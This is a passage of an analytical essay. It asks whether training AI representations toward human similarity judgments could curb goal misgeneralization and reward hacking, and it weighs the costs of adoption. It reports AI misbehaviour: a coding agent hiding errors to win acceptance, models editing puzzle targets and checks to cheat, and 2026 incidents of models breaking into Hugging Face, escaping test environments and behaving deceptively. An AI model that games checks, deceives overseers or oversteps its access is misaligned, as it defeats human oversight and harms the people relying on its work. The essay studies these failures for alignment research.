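For nine of the ten values, agents with more human-like similarities earned more reward on new actions and chose fewer bad ones. Difficulty was the exception, perhaps because people differ in what they find hard.

The results during learning were weaker. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, the more human-like agents took more bad actions. Wynn and colleagues found that these were mostly actions rated just below 50, and that the same agents took far fewer of the very bad ones. A developer who cares most about severe harm might accept that trade-off, even though a simple count of bad actions would favor the less human-like agents.

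### Why similarity affects what an agent learns

Wynn and colleagues also derived a formula for a simple case, in which an agent knows the ratings of two actions and has to predict the rating of a third:

prediction = *c*<sub>g</sub>(*y*<sub>1</sub> + *y*<sub>2</sub>) / (σ² + *c*<sub>p</sub>)

Here *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub> are the known ratings, and σ² is the variance of each. The covariance *c*<sub>p</sub> measures how similar the two known actions are, and *c*<sub>g</sub> measures how similar the new action is to each of them.

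Suppose the variance is 1, both ratings are 1 and *c*<sub>p</sub> is 0.2. For a teacher with human similarities, *c*<sub>g</sub> is 0.6 and the predicted value of the new action is 0.6 × 2 / 1.2 = 1.0. For a student with a *c*<sub>g</sub> of 0.3, the predicted value is 0.5. The ratings are the same, but the student's prediction is half as large because the student underestimates how similar the new action is to actions people liked.

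A mistake about the two known actions causes a smaller error. If the student gets *c*<sub>g</sub> right but puts *c*<sub>p</sub> at 0.5 instead of 0.2, it predicts 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8. The error is 0.2 rather than 0.5, although the similarity was off by 0.3 in both cases. The experiment showed the same pattern. For morality, human-likeness had a correlation of 0.77 with reward on new actions when measured only between old and new actions, and 0.50 when measured only among the old ones. Human judgments are therefore most useful when they compare the training situations with the ones an agent will meet later.

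### What the experiment leaves out

Wynn and colleagues gave the agents their similarities directly rather than training a network with a regularizer. In another experiment, they gradually moved each language model's table toward the human one, and the agents improved on every measure. This is better evidence that the similarities themselves matter than the comparison between the 20 language models, which also differed in other ways. But editing a table of 1,225 numbers is much easier than changing a network's representations without damaging its other abilities.

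The agents also had no learned goals that could differ from the intended one, because their reward was the human rating itself and no proxy was available. The coding agent's problem arises only when two goals earn the same reward in training, which never happened in the bandit task.

In a control experiment, the researchers gave agents the human similarity ratings directly, and the agents still did not always choose well. On new actions, they chose an immoral action in only about 18 of 1,000 steps, but an uncompassionate one in about 410.

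The effect nearly disappeared when nine modern language models played the game through written prompts. The correlation with reward was only 0.10. Most models took fewer than one immoral action on average, presumably because their training had already covered such moral judgments. The task was too easy to show whether a regularizer would help a frontier model. The researchers describe representational alignment as "helpful (although not sufficient)" for aligning an AI's values with people's.

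### A network trained on human comparisons

Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, came closer to the regularizer by training a network on odd-one-out answers. People watched three movements of a robot arm and picked the two most similar. The researchers then used the network's representations to learn each person's reward function, a score for how well a movement suits that person. For example, someone carrying a full mug might want the arm to stay away from a laptop.

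Ten people answered 100 similarity questions each. The trained network represented the features that mattered, height above the table and distance from the laptop, about twice as well as a network with random weights. It also predicted people's preferences better, even for someone whose similarity answers the researchers had left out of training.

Preference predictions improved much less than in simulation. Bobu and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of judging three-dimensional movements on a flat screen. They also did not train a robot's behavior on these representations, leaving that to future work. Their results therefore show that human comparisons can help a system learn what people want, but not that a robot would act on what it had learned.

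### The case for shared concepts

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, argue that an AI can't reliably work out what people value without knowing which concepts they use. In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. She doesn't realize the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it's unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

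The researchers simulated this with mazes. The walker reached the preferred goal in only one of three mazes, and a standard method for inferring goals from behavior produced the wrong preference with high confidence. A method that also inferred whether the walker knew about the shortcuts produced the correct preference. When 100 people watched the same routes, their inferences resembled those of the second method.

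Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on the harm from ignoring a person's concepts. The limit is proportional to γ / (1 − γ)², where γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. This factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so the possible harm is far greater for agents that plan a long way ahead.

This supports teaching an AI about human concepts, but not necessarily making its own representations more human. The observer has to understand that Alice thinks the building is locked without sharing her mistake, or it couldn't show her the way to the bakery. The study is also about inferring a person's goals, whereas inner alignment is about the goals an AI acquires. A coding agent might correctly infer that a customer wants working software and still aim to get its code accepted instead.

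A more direct argument is that shared concepts narrow the range of goals that training is likely to produce. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a version of it in an essay on whether AI motivations will be too alien to be safe. He writes that natural selection couldn't make people care directly about genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it until recently. An AI, however, learns early on from human text what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean, which makes these concepts more likely to shape its motivations. He adds that an AI could also understand them without caring about them. If he is right, ordinary pretraining already provides much of the benefit, so a regularizer would add less.

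Two other studies give this argument some indirect support. In *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases* (2022), agents that also trained on people's descriptions of their tasks acquired more human-like inductive biases, which are tendencies to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) examines how training a language model on one of 66 values changes its behavior on the others. It uses representations that predict these changes to measure how similar a developer's chosen values are to one another, and this similarity correlated with the resulting model's robustness. So representations seem to carry information about how values generalize, though this study did not make them more human-like.

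The formula from the bandit study shows when shared concepts would help the coding agent. Suppose the agent has made two genuine fixes, each rated 1, and is now considering hiding an error message. If people rate the similarity between hiding the message and a real fix at 0.1, the agent predicts a reward of about 0.17 and has little reason to try it. If they rate it at 0.6 because the screen looks the same afterward, the agent predicts 1.0. People who can't tell a hidden bug from a fixed one will give the higher similarity, and they are the customers the agent could fool. The developer would therefore need raters who know what the code does.

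### Proxy goals made of human concepts

The main objection is that a proxy can be as human a concept as the intended goal. People understand "the customer accepts it" at least as easily as "the software works", so making an agent's concepts more human-like could make both goals easier to learn.

The bandit results are consistent with this. Agents with more human-like similarities tended to earn more reward on new actions, and the correlation was at least as strong for popularity (0.45) and social status (0.55) as for honesty (0.41) and fairness (0.35). An agent rewarded for pleasing people would presumably benefit from human-like concepts as much as one rewarded for being honest.

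*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a proxy goal learned in the video game Pong. The opponent's paddle always follows the ball, so an agent can play well by watching the paddle instead of the ball. When the researchers hid the opponent, an ordinary agent with high scores failed even to catch the ball. The ball and the paddle are both simple human concepts, and having both concepts does not determine which object an agent follows.

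Human concepts did help the researchers find and correct the problem. They built agents that choose actions using readable quantities, such as the distance between two objects. A person can see that such an agent relies on the opponent's position and remove that input. A similar inspection might reveal that the coding agent tracks acceptance. But a regularizer does not label a network's internal features, so the developer would still need separate tools to find them.

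The problem is worse if the reward itself is wrong. Suppose that customers sometimes accept broken fixes during training. Pursuing acceptance then earns more reward than pursuing working software, so training favors it. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how the developer measures success. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an essay about a hypothetical AI that learns somewhat as the brain does, describes an extreme case in which the AI kidnaps people's families to force them to give positive feedback. It argues that continued training makes the AI's motivations fit the reward ever more closely, including the reward's errors, and that standard kinds of regularization would not solve this. The essay does not discuss human similarity judgments, but a similarity penalty would also leave the faulty reward in place.

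### Do safe motivations have to be human-like?

Carlsmith wrote his essay partly in response to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods give AIs strange drives that would be catastrophic in more powerful systems. He agrees that the drives may well be strange, but he thinks an AI's motivations need only produce safe behavior on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. Similarly, image models can recognize ordinary cats reliably even though they make mistakes on specially altered pictures that would not fool a person.

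He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The AI is safe if a lie wouldn't be dangerous in any of those cases. Honest people also disagree about unusual cases, and we don't conclude that one of them must be untrustworthy.

How closely an AI's concept must match the human one depends on how the AI uses it. An AI can recognize a cat in a photograph with a less exact concept than it needs to produce the most cat-like image possible, because producing that image means searching for extremes, where small errors in the concept matter. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to build AIs that follow instructions and reject dangerous actions, rather than AIs that maximize some long-term goal. He notes that the classic argument for AI risk implies that even an AI with exactly the right long-term goals would take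 over the world to achieve them. If so, human-like goals would not be enough for safety, and Carlsmith's view implies that they may not be necessary either.

If every customer checks the code, the coding agent's proxy does no harm, so a company could spend its money on automatic tests and monitoring instead of human similarity data. The agent becomes a problem when customers can't check its code. This will be common with frontier agents, because people use them for work they couldn't do or verify themselves.

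Carlsmith also concedes that alien motivations are harder to predict in new situations, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on them in AIs smarter than people. The regularizer might therefore help developers predict where an agent will fail, even if it doesn't give the agent better goals, but nobody has measured that benefit either.

### Humans are not safe models

An AI that copied the whole human mind would copy its faults as well. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* acknowledges that people fight wars, favor their own groups and can be manipulated, and that great intelligence does not make them ethical. It proposes copying selectively, taking features such as robust perception, cooperation and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want) while avoiding known faults.

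That answer works well for judgments about objects. A model that learns to group lizards with fish does not also learn human ambition or prejudice. The answer works less well for judgments about plans and actions, because those judgments can reflect human flaws. Employees sometimes hide mistakes from customers, and some raters may see a reassuring lie as close to ordinary politeness. Training on their answers would bring the coding agent's representations of reassuring lies and politeness closer together.

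Even the features worth copying can serve a bad goal. Theory of mind would help the coding agent understand what a customer needs, but it would also help the agent predict what the customer won't notice. The roadmap itself warns that some ways of replicating the brain could increase risk.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to compare goal misgeneralization, reward hacking or deception in otherwise identical models trained with and without a human-representational regularizer. Merlin and Toneva compared brain-tuned language models with suitable controls, but they measured language ability. Going by its title, the paper on ReSO, which trains language models to match human moral judgments, reports safety that generalizes. Safer answers would be encouraging, but they would not show what an agent does when a proxy conflicts with the intended goal.

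Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment mentioned in the NeuroAI roadmap in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*. They added fMRI recordings of moral decisions to the training of four language models with 108 to 864 million parameters. Across 450 training runs, the recordings did not reliably improve the models' answers to moral questions. They also did not make the models' representations significantly better at predicting brain activity, with the best score rising only from 0.271 to 0.273. Since the training barely changed how human-like the models were, the experiment can't show whether making them more human-like would have helped.

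Researchers have already run this kind of comparison for other methods. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) provides an open training environment in which a language model learns to cheat for reward and then behaves worse on other tests. It reports four or five training runs per setting. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable (inoculation prompting) reduced the wider misbehavior, as did making the tasks harder to cheat on. Fine-tuning the model on invented documents to give it a protective belief did not help, even though its answers suggested it had accepted the belief. A regularizer could fail in the same way, by changing what a model says about concepts without changing what it learns from reward.

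The closest successful test used eye movements. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that learns to drive by imitating people. If the camera shows a brake light on the dashboard, the car may learn to brake when that light is on instead of when the traffic light is red. To prevent such mistakes, the researchers recorded where expert players and drivers looked and added a penalty for departing from the human gaze. This penalty has the same form as the human-representational regularizer.

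The data covered 1,160 minutes of Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving. The method improved on plain imitation by about 179% more than the next best method did in the games, and by 76% more in driving. So a penalty based on human data can steer an agent away from a misleading cue, at least when the agent is small and learns by imitation.

Similarity judgments might not help in the way gaze data does. A driver looks at the traffic light rather than the dashboard light, so gaze shows which one matters even if the two always change together. People comparing the same scenes for similarity will group the braking scenes together, and an agent can reproduce that grouping from either light. To separate the two, the researchers would have to include scenes in which only one light is on. For the coding agent, that means examples of broken software that a customer accepted. A developer who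 can produce and recognize such examples could also use them in ordinary training with the correct reward, which may be the cheaper way to discourage the proxy.

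## Whether a developer under competition would adopt it

A frontier company could easily pay for a regularizer that pushes a model's representations toward human ones, but under competition it has little reason to do so until someone shows that the method makes language models safer or better. The effect on the finished model matters more than the cost of training, because even a small loss of ability can drive customers to a rival.

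### Who pays and who benefits

A company that uses the regularizer pays the whole cost. If the regularizer stops an AI agent from causing harm, most of the benefit goes to the people the agent would have harmed. Some goes to rival companies, which would have suffered from a public backlash against AI. Economists call these benefits to outsiders positive externalities.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies compete, and that each company that adopts the method spends $10 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm. Of that harm, $8 million would have fallen on the adopter through lawsuits and lost customers, $8 million on its rival through distrust of AI, and $84 million on everyone else. The table shows one company's gain or loss compared with neither adopting the method.

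| | Rival adopts | Rival does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Company adopts | +$6 million | −$2 million |
| Company does not adopt | +$8 million | $0 |

The company is $2 million better off if it doesn't adopt the method, whatever its rival does. Both companies would gain if both adopted it, and the public would gain far more, but they would need an agreement or a law to make that happen.

This dilemma depends on the method's price. For a model that cost $1 billion to pretrain, one pass of fine-tuning with ordinary text and a frozen copy of the model would cost about $194,000. At that price, the company in the example would gain about $7.8 million by adopting alone. But nobody knows how much harm the method prevents. If it prevents none, the company would waste $194,000 and a few weeks of engineering.

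### How large a tax the market allows

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike claims that companies in a highly competitive market can't take on significant alignment taxes unless someone enforces the same standards on all of them. Suppose several companies have equally capable pretrained models, and one company's safety training makes its model worse at translation. Customers who need translation will go to a competitor. Businesses that build software on a model can switch especially easily, so Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive.

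Leike's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with cautious restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions, and more people used them. Leike notes that this is only a correlation, because the products also differed in other ways.

Leike measures this tax in extra computing, so a 10% tax would cost a company that spends $5 billion a year running its models another $500 million a year. Including the human term in 1% of every pretraining batch would add a one-time cost of $10 million per model.

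Fine-tuning doesn't make a model larger, so each answer costs the same to produce. The regularizer would have a performance tax only if it made the answers worse. Concept training made small language models slightly worse at next-word prediction but not at multiple-choice tests. A company would want to see the same comparison on its own model before risking the loss of customers.

Delay could matter more than the cost of training. Comparing several safety proposals, Kokotajlo guessed that training an AI to have human values would be fairly cheap and reduce performance only slightly, but would take longer than other approaches because it is hard to get right. The regularizer could also take longer, since the developer has to search for good settings and repeat its evaluations. A company racing to release first might skip it because of the delay alone.

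Kokotajlo also worries more generally that aligned AIs will be at a disadvantage when competing with unaligned ones, because at least one unaligned AI will act unethically in ways the aligned ones won't. But he thinks the disadvantage may be small, and would then matter only under extremely intense competition. A rival that skipped the fine-tuning would save about 0.02% of its pretraining bill, which is hardly an advantage unless the method also makes models worse.

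Leike points out that even a company with no competitors loses money when its model is less useful or arrives later. Such a company would therefore also want to know what it gets in return for the loss.

### Methods that pay for themselves

Some safety measures, known as alignment windfalls, also make a company more money, usually within a year. Companies adopt these without any agreement or law requiring them to.

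The regularizer seems to improve image models, so a company selling image recognition might adopt it for robustness alone. But most of AligNet's gain in one-shot accuracy did not depend on human data, so the company would keep using that data only until a cheaper method, such as distillation or a better base model, gave the same accuracy. Stronger image models also gained less from AligNet, so a product team might well drop the method at its next upgrade and lose any safety benefit with it.

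A company that wants only robustness would also use the method differently. It would choose the λ that gives the highest accuracy and have no reason to check whether another value better aligned the model's goals. It would buy human judgments about photographs, even though judgments about plans are more relevant to inner alignment. So the method could become common in commercial image models without helping to answer the safety question.

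Profitable techniques may also spread slowly. A company that finds one has a reason to keep it secret, even though the public would benefit if every developer used it.

Safety can sell a product. Volvo advertised crumple zones and airbags for decades, and buyers came to associate its cars with safety. An AI company would find it harder to sell the regularizer this way, because customers can't see how a model groups lizards and fish. They would notice if a coding agent stopped hiding its errors, but the company would first have to show that the regularizer has that effect.

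### How training on human feedback spread

Training on human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known alignment method that companies adopted commercially, and it had an alignment tax. The first version of InstructGPT did worse than before this training on some standard tests of question answering and translation. According to Leike, the team recovered most, but not all, of the loss by mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning.

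Leike writes that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to untuned models of similar size. People comparing answers to real users' prompts preferred, on average, a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given examples of what to do. Leike explains that a pretrained model isn't trained to help, so people struggle to get useful work out of it. Standard benchmarks did not capture that difference. The comparison also didn't account for content restrictions, which may have made InstructGPT less useful to some people.

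RLHF also cost far more than the regularizer would, if Leike's guess of at least 5% of GPT-3's development cost is right. Companies paid for it because users could see the improvement within minutes. Users might not notice any difference in a model whose representations had more human-like similarities, particularly if it already answered questions about similarity almost as people do.

RLHF is therefore a precedent for adopting expensive safety methods that improve the product. It is much weaker evidence that developers will adopt methods whose main benefit would be to prevent rare failures that most customers never see.

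### Other claims on the safety budget

Even a company that wants to spend more on safety has to choose between methods, and several alternatives to the regularizer have evidence from language models. Experiments in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* and in Yuan's work on preference training showed heavy losses on some tasks, but a developer would at least know which abilities to check.

Inoculation prompting would probably cost much less than the regularizer, because it changes only the instructions a model sees during training. For a developer worried about reward hacking, its success in *Shallow Beliefs* is also more directly relevant than any result from the regularizer.

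In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI says it now applies its main alignment techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning. It also says it is improving the models that assign rewards so that they better detect and discourage unsafe behavior, and training models to be more honest about what they did. OpenAI gives no figures for how these techniques affect capability, but unlike a similarity penalty, they change what the model earns reward for.

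Projects using these methods compete with other work for engineers and secure systems as well as money. After a security incident in July, OpenAI had to check its research workloads one by one before they could resume, and many were still on hold in August while engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work. Researchers who wanted to try a regularizer on a frontier model would have needed some of the same engineers and secure systems, and would have had to justify putting their project ahead of one with better evidence.

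A developer could also combine the regularizer with the other methods, since a model can have both better rewards and more human-like representations. The regularizer is then worth only what it adds to the other methods.

### What OpenAI has recently given up for safety

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows that a frontier company will sometimes make large sacrifices. Fortune (2026) reported that in July OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and that OpenAI did not find out until a week later.

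| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Announced August 18 | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that its upcoming Astra model might pose a critical cybersecurity risk |
| Announced August 18 | Expanded monitoring, at roughly 20% of the inference computing it monitors | The same |
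| September 20 to October 1 | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access |
| September 28 | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's results on alignment tests |

The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, while adding the human term to 1% of every pretraining batch would lengthen a 100-day run by one day. Monitoring $100 million of computing at this rate would cost a company about $20 million, enough for more than 100 single-pass fine-tuning runs with the regularizer.

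The 20% is also twice the tax that Leike thought might be prohibitive. The two figures are not quite comparable, because in August OpenAI required the monitoring mainly for training, testing and the use of Astra with tools, and customers don't pay directly for much of that work. Still, OpenAI's requirement shows that a company can accept a large tax despite competition when it believes it has a serious problem.

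Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI more in lost sales. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) reports that the company had planned to release the model in October, in ChatGPT and its programming product Codex. OpenAI had described Astra as state-of-the-art in software engineering and several other fields. But *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was highly deceptive and willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so OpenAI lost some weeks rather than a whole generation of models.

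In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged that stronger evidence requirements slow the company's releases, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Twelve days later, OpenAI wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost." It has not given a dollar figure for the slower releases or the pause.

In every case, OpenAI was responding to something it had observed, such as a break-in or a bad test result. But no one has identified a failure in a frontier model that the regularizer would fix. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable. A method with no measured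 effect on goals would add nothing to that argument, and it could create more work, since the company would have to show that its earlier safety tests still applied to the changed model.

The same requirements could eventually encourage developers to adopt the method. A developer earns nothing from a model that fails its alignment tests, so a method that helps the model pass is worth as much as the sales that would otherwise be lost. If adding the regularizer to a model like GPT-6.1 Astra made it less deceptive, OpenAI would have a commercial reason to use it. But a company in a hurry might choose whatever raises test scores fastest, including training that teaches a model to behave well in tests without changing its goals.

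Not all of OpenAI's rivals slowed down with it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's August announcement came days after Anthropic insisted its own safety measures were good enough to continue. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes a late release more costly. OpenAI therefore accepted a significant alignment tax while its closest competitor did not, which counts against the strictest reading of Leike's claim. But the break-in had been OpenAI's own, so it had more to lose than Anthropic if something similar happened again.

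Competition may also limit a developer's willingness to use this training. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote in its safety framework that "we may adjust our requirements" if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company that reserves the right to relax its most important safeguards in that case would probably drop an optional training method sooner.

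### Laws, lawsuits and shared limits

Governments can change these incentives by making companies bear more of the harm they cause. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from testing environments, and is seeking a court order requiring safeguards, EconoTimes reported. If legal risk raised the adopter's own share of the harm in the two-company example from $8 million to $12 million, adopting the $10 million method would pay off whatever the rival did.

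Existing rules do not require this method. OpenAI (2026) lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the requirements its practices are meant to satisfy. Both cover how companies manage and disclose serious risks, and neither requires developers to match human similarity judgments. A company could mention a regularizer among its safeguards, but regulators would presumably care more about measures with a known effect.

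Some people want governments to go further. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its decision but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Government intervention would bring the market closer to Leike's condition that the same standards bind everyone.

OpenAI has asked for something similar. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their systems become relative to people. A company could pass each limit only after showing it had enough safeguards. They argue that without shared rules, cautious companies will fall behind. However, the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules (Constantin,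 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

If such limits took effect, a performance tax would matter less. A company able to build a model well above the limit could use a safety method that makes its model somewhat less capable and still reach the limit, which its rivals could not exceed either. Developers would then judge the regularizer by how its safety benefits compare with those of other methods, rather than by whether it also improves the product.

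OpenAI's suggested measure, perplexity, could cause difficulties because concept training made it worse without lowering scores on multiple-choice tests. A company could conceivably use a similar method to make its model look weaker than it is and stay within the limit, so the agreement would also need other tests of ability.

Requiring every developer to use the regularizer would be premature, because it would burden them all equally without any assurance of a benefit. Requiring them instead to show that their agents pursue the intended goals would leave them free to try the regularizer and give them a reason to find out whether it works.

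### Where adoption might start

Google DeepMind researchers helped write the AligNet paper, and the company released the code and models. The release makes the method easier for others to try, but it is not evidence that Google uses the method in its products. Outsiders would have trouble knowing whether it does, because frontier companies keep many details of their training secret. The first commercial users may well be companies that sell image search or recognition, since they can use the released models and measure the benefit on their own photographs.

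A frontier company might find it easiest to start with a model it never sells. Leike argues that performance taxes matter less when an AI does alignment research inside a company, because the AI doesn't have to win customers. In his example, without a tax, the research needed to align a new system would cost 1% as much as developing that system. A 1,000% tax would raise this to only 11%, which a company might accept. The development cost and the delay would matter more, though the regularizer's development cost should be low.

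An internal research model's goals also matter a great deal, since it would help determine how its successors are trained. But Leike warns that the calculation works only if the next generation's performance tax isn't much larger than the current one's, because otherwise the taxes compound. A regularizer that slightly weakened each generation of research models could slow the safety work it was meant to support.

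## Setting a break-even point and the tests that would inform it

A developer should adopt the regularizer if the harm it prevents is worth more than its cost. Nobody has measured how much harm it prevents, but a developer can calculate how much it would have to prevent to break even, then design an experiment that could detect an effect of that size.

### The break-even inequality

Adopting the method pays if:

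*p* × *r* × *L* × *s* > data + compute + engineering + delay + lost performance − product gains

Here *p* is the probability that the released model does serious harm by pursuing an unintended goal, and *r* is the relative reduction in that probability. An *r* of 25% would reduce a 4% risk to 3%. *L* is the total loss if the harm happens, and *s* is the share of that loss the company bears. The costs are the three taxes from *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, split into smaller items.

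Dividing the net cost by *p* × *L* × *s* gives the smallest reduction that pays. For society as a whole, *s* is 1.

The following example is for a model that cost $1 billion to pretrain. The data and compute figures come from the earlier estimates, and the rest are invented.

| Input | Assumption | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of serious harm | Over the model's time on the market | 5% |
| Total loss | If the harm happens | $20 billion |
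| Company's share of the loss | Lawsuits and lost customers | 10% |
| Data | 4.7 million expert judgments about plans | $12 million |
| Compute | Ten single-pass fine-tuning runs | $2 million |
| Engineering | Ten people for six months | $5 million |
| Delay | Seven days at $5 million a day | $35 million |
| Lost performance | 0.5% more computing, on $5 billion a year | $25 million |
| Product gains | None | $0 |

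The costs add up to $79 million. The expected harm is $1 billion, of which the company bears $100 million. The method therefore has to prevent 79% of the harm for the company to break even, but only 7.9% for society to break even.

Society's break-even point may be even lower, because if the delay sends customers to a rival, the rival gains some of what the company loses. If rivals gain half of what the company loses from delay and lower performance, society's break-even point falls to 4.9%.

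| Change to the example | Smallest reduction that pays for the company | For society |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 7.9% |
| Free data | 67% | 6.7% |
| No lost performance | 54% | 5.4% |
| No delay | 44% | 4.4% |
| No delay and no lost performance | 19% | 1.9% |
| Performance loss of 2% instead of 0.5% | Never pays | 15.4% |
| Probability of harm 1% instead of 5% | Never pays | 39.5% |

Delay and lost performance make up about three-quarters of the cost, so cheaper human data would not help much. A developer could save more by searching for good settings on an older model, so that the search doesn't hold up a release.

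The probability of harm matters even more, and it is the hardest input to estimate. If it is 1%, eliminating the risk would save the company only $20 million.

Product gains could also change the answer. In this example, the method would pay for itself even without any safety benefit if it saved the company 1.1% of its computing bill. Only gains that depend on the human data should count.

### An experiment with four arms

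The missing experiment would split many copies of a model into four groups, or arms, give each arm a different kind of fine-tuning, and then train all the copies on the same task.

| Arm | Fine-tuning before the task | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No regularizer | Ordinary training with the same amount of computing | Gives the baseline |
| Human-aligned teacher | Similarity labels from a teacher fitted to human judgments | Tests the method |
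| Unaligned teacher | Labels from the same teacher without the human data | Shows what imitating a teacher achieves |
| Shuffled human labels | Labels from a teacher fitted to judgments about the wrong items | Shows whether any similar penalty would do |

The main comparison is between the human-aligned and unaligned teachers, because Muttenthaler and colleagues used that contrast to isolate the effect of human data on accuracy. All three arms with a teacher should use the same triplets and have the same tuning budget for λ and the temperature. Otherwise the human-aligned arm might perform better only because it was tuned more carefully.

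To shuffle the labels, researchers should swap the items' names once, so that every judgment about lizards applies to, say, chairs. This keeps the labels' structure but removes their meaning. If researchers reassigned every answer at random, each option would get about a third of the answers, and the teacher would learn that all items are equally similar.

The agents should train on a task where the intended goal and a proxy lead to the same behavior, and then be tested in situations where they lead to different behavior. The bandit experiment by Wynn and colleagues included no such situations.

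Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize this setup in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a training level non-distinguishing if every optimal way to pursue the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. In a distinguishing level, an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still do badly at the true goal. They prove that an agent that always pursues the proxy can survive training if distinguishing levels are rare enough. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, training finds agents within 0.02 of the best possible average, and 1% of levels are distinguishing. Failing all the distinguishing levels lowers an agent's average reward by at most 0.01, so training may never correct the agent.

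Researchers should repeat the experiment at several model sizes and test the agents again after further reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks, measuring agreement with human similarity judgments each time. If the human-like structure has disappeared after the further training, a failure to reduce proxy-following is weak evidence about whether that structure would have helped.

### Two tests that already exist

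CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

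Langosco and colleagues counted agents that died or got stuck as capability failures, and separately counted agents that pursued the wrong goal by missing the coin and reaching the end. The four-arm experiment needs the same distinction, because a regularizer that made agents clumsy would also stop them from reaching the end. Some agents will touch the coin by accident, so the researchers calculated how often that would happen if the coin were invisible.

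To use CoinRun, researchers would need human judgments about game screens, including some with the coin away from the wall.

In CoinRun, the regularizer would also have to beat a simple fix. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, with almost no downside. The regularizer would be most useful where developers can't produce such examples or don't know which ones they need.

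The other test gives language models a number puzzle. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a model has to combine given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. It receives one file with the puzzle and another with the code that checks the answer, and it can edit both. One model failed to reach 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, so it changed the target to 175, which it could reach.

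The reward in training depends only on whether the check passes. The researchers separately compute whether the model solved the original puzzle, so they can measure cheating exactly. Of eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, only two learned to cheat when reinforcement learning came first. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers then fine-tuned the other models on example solutions, about 1.2% of which cheated. One of these, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated on more than 96% of the puzzles by the end, while Llama 3.1 8B almost never cheated.

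Neither of these models would be ideal for testing a regularizer, because one nearly always cheats and the other hardly ever does. Qwen2.5-3B is a better starting point, because its cheating rate leveled off at about 19% when 5% of its examples contained cheating.

As published, Countdown-Code tests reward hacking, because a model can earn the full reward in training by cheating. Researchers could adapt it to test goal misgeneralization by locking the puzzle's numbers and the checking code during training and unlocking them afterward. During training, a model could then pass only by solving the puzzle. Running both versions would show whether the regularizer helps when the reward is faulty, when it is correct, both, or neither.

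Khalifa and colleagues also tested their models on ordinary programming problems. One model cheated in 4% of the solutions that passed the visible tests before training, and in 41% afterward. Counting only passing solutions matters because a model that can't pass any tests would otherwise look honest. If the regularizer helped on both games, researchers could move on to longer tasks that involve tools, such as those in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026).

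### Why the training run is the unit to count

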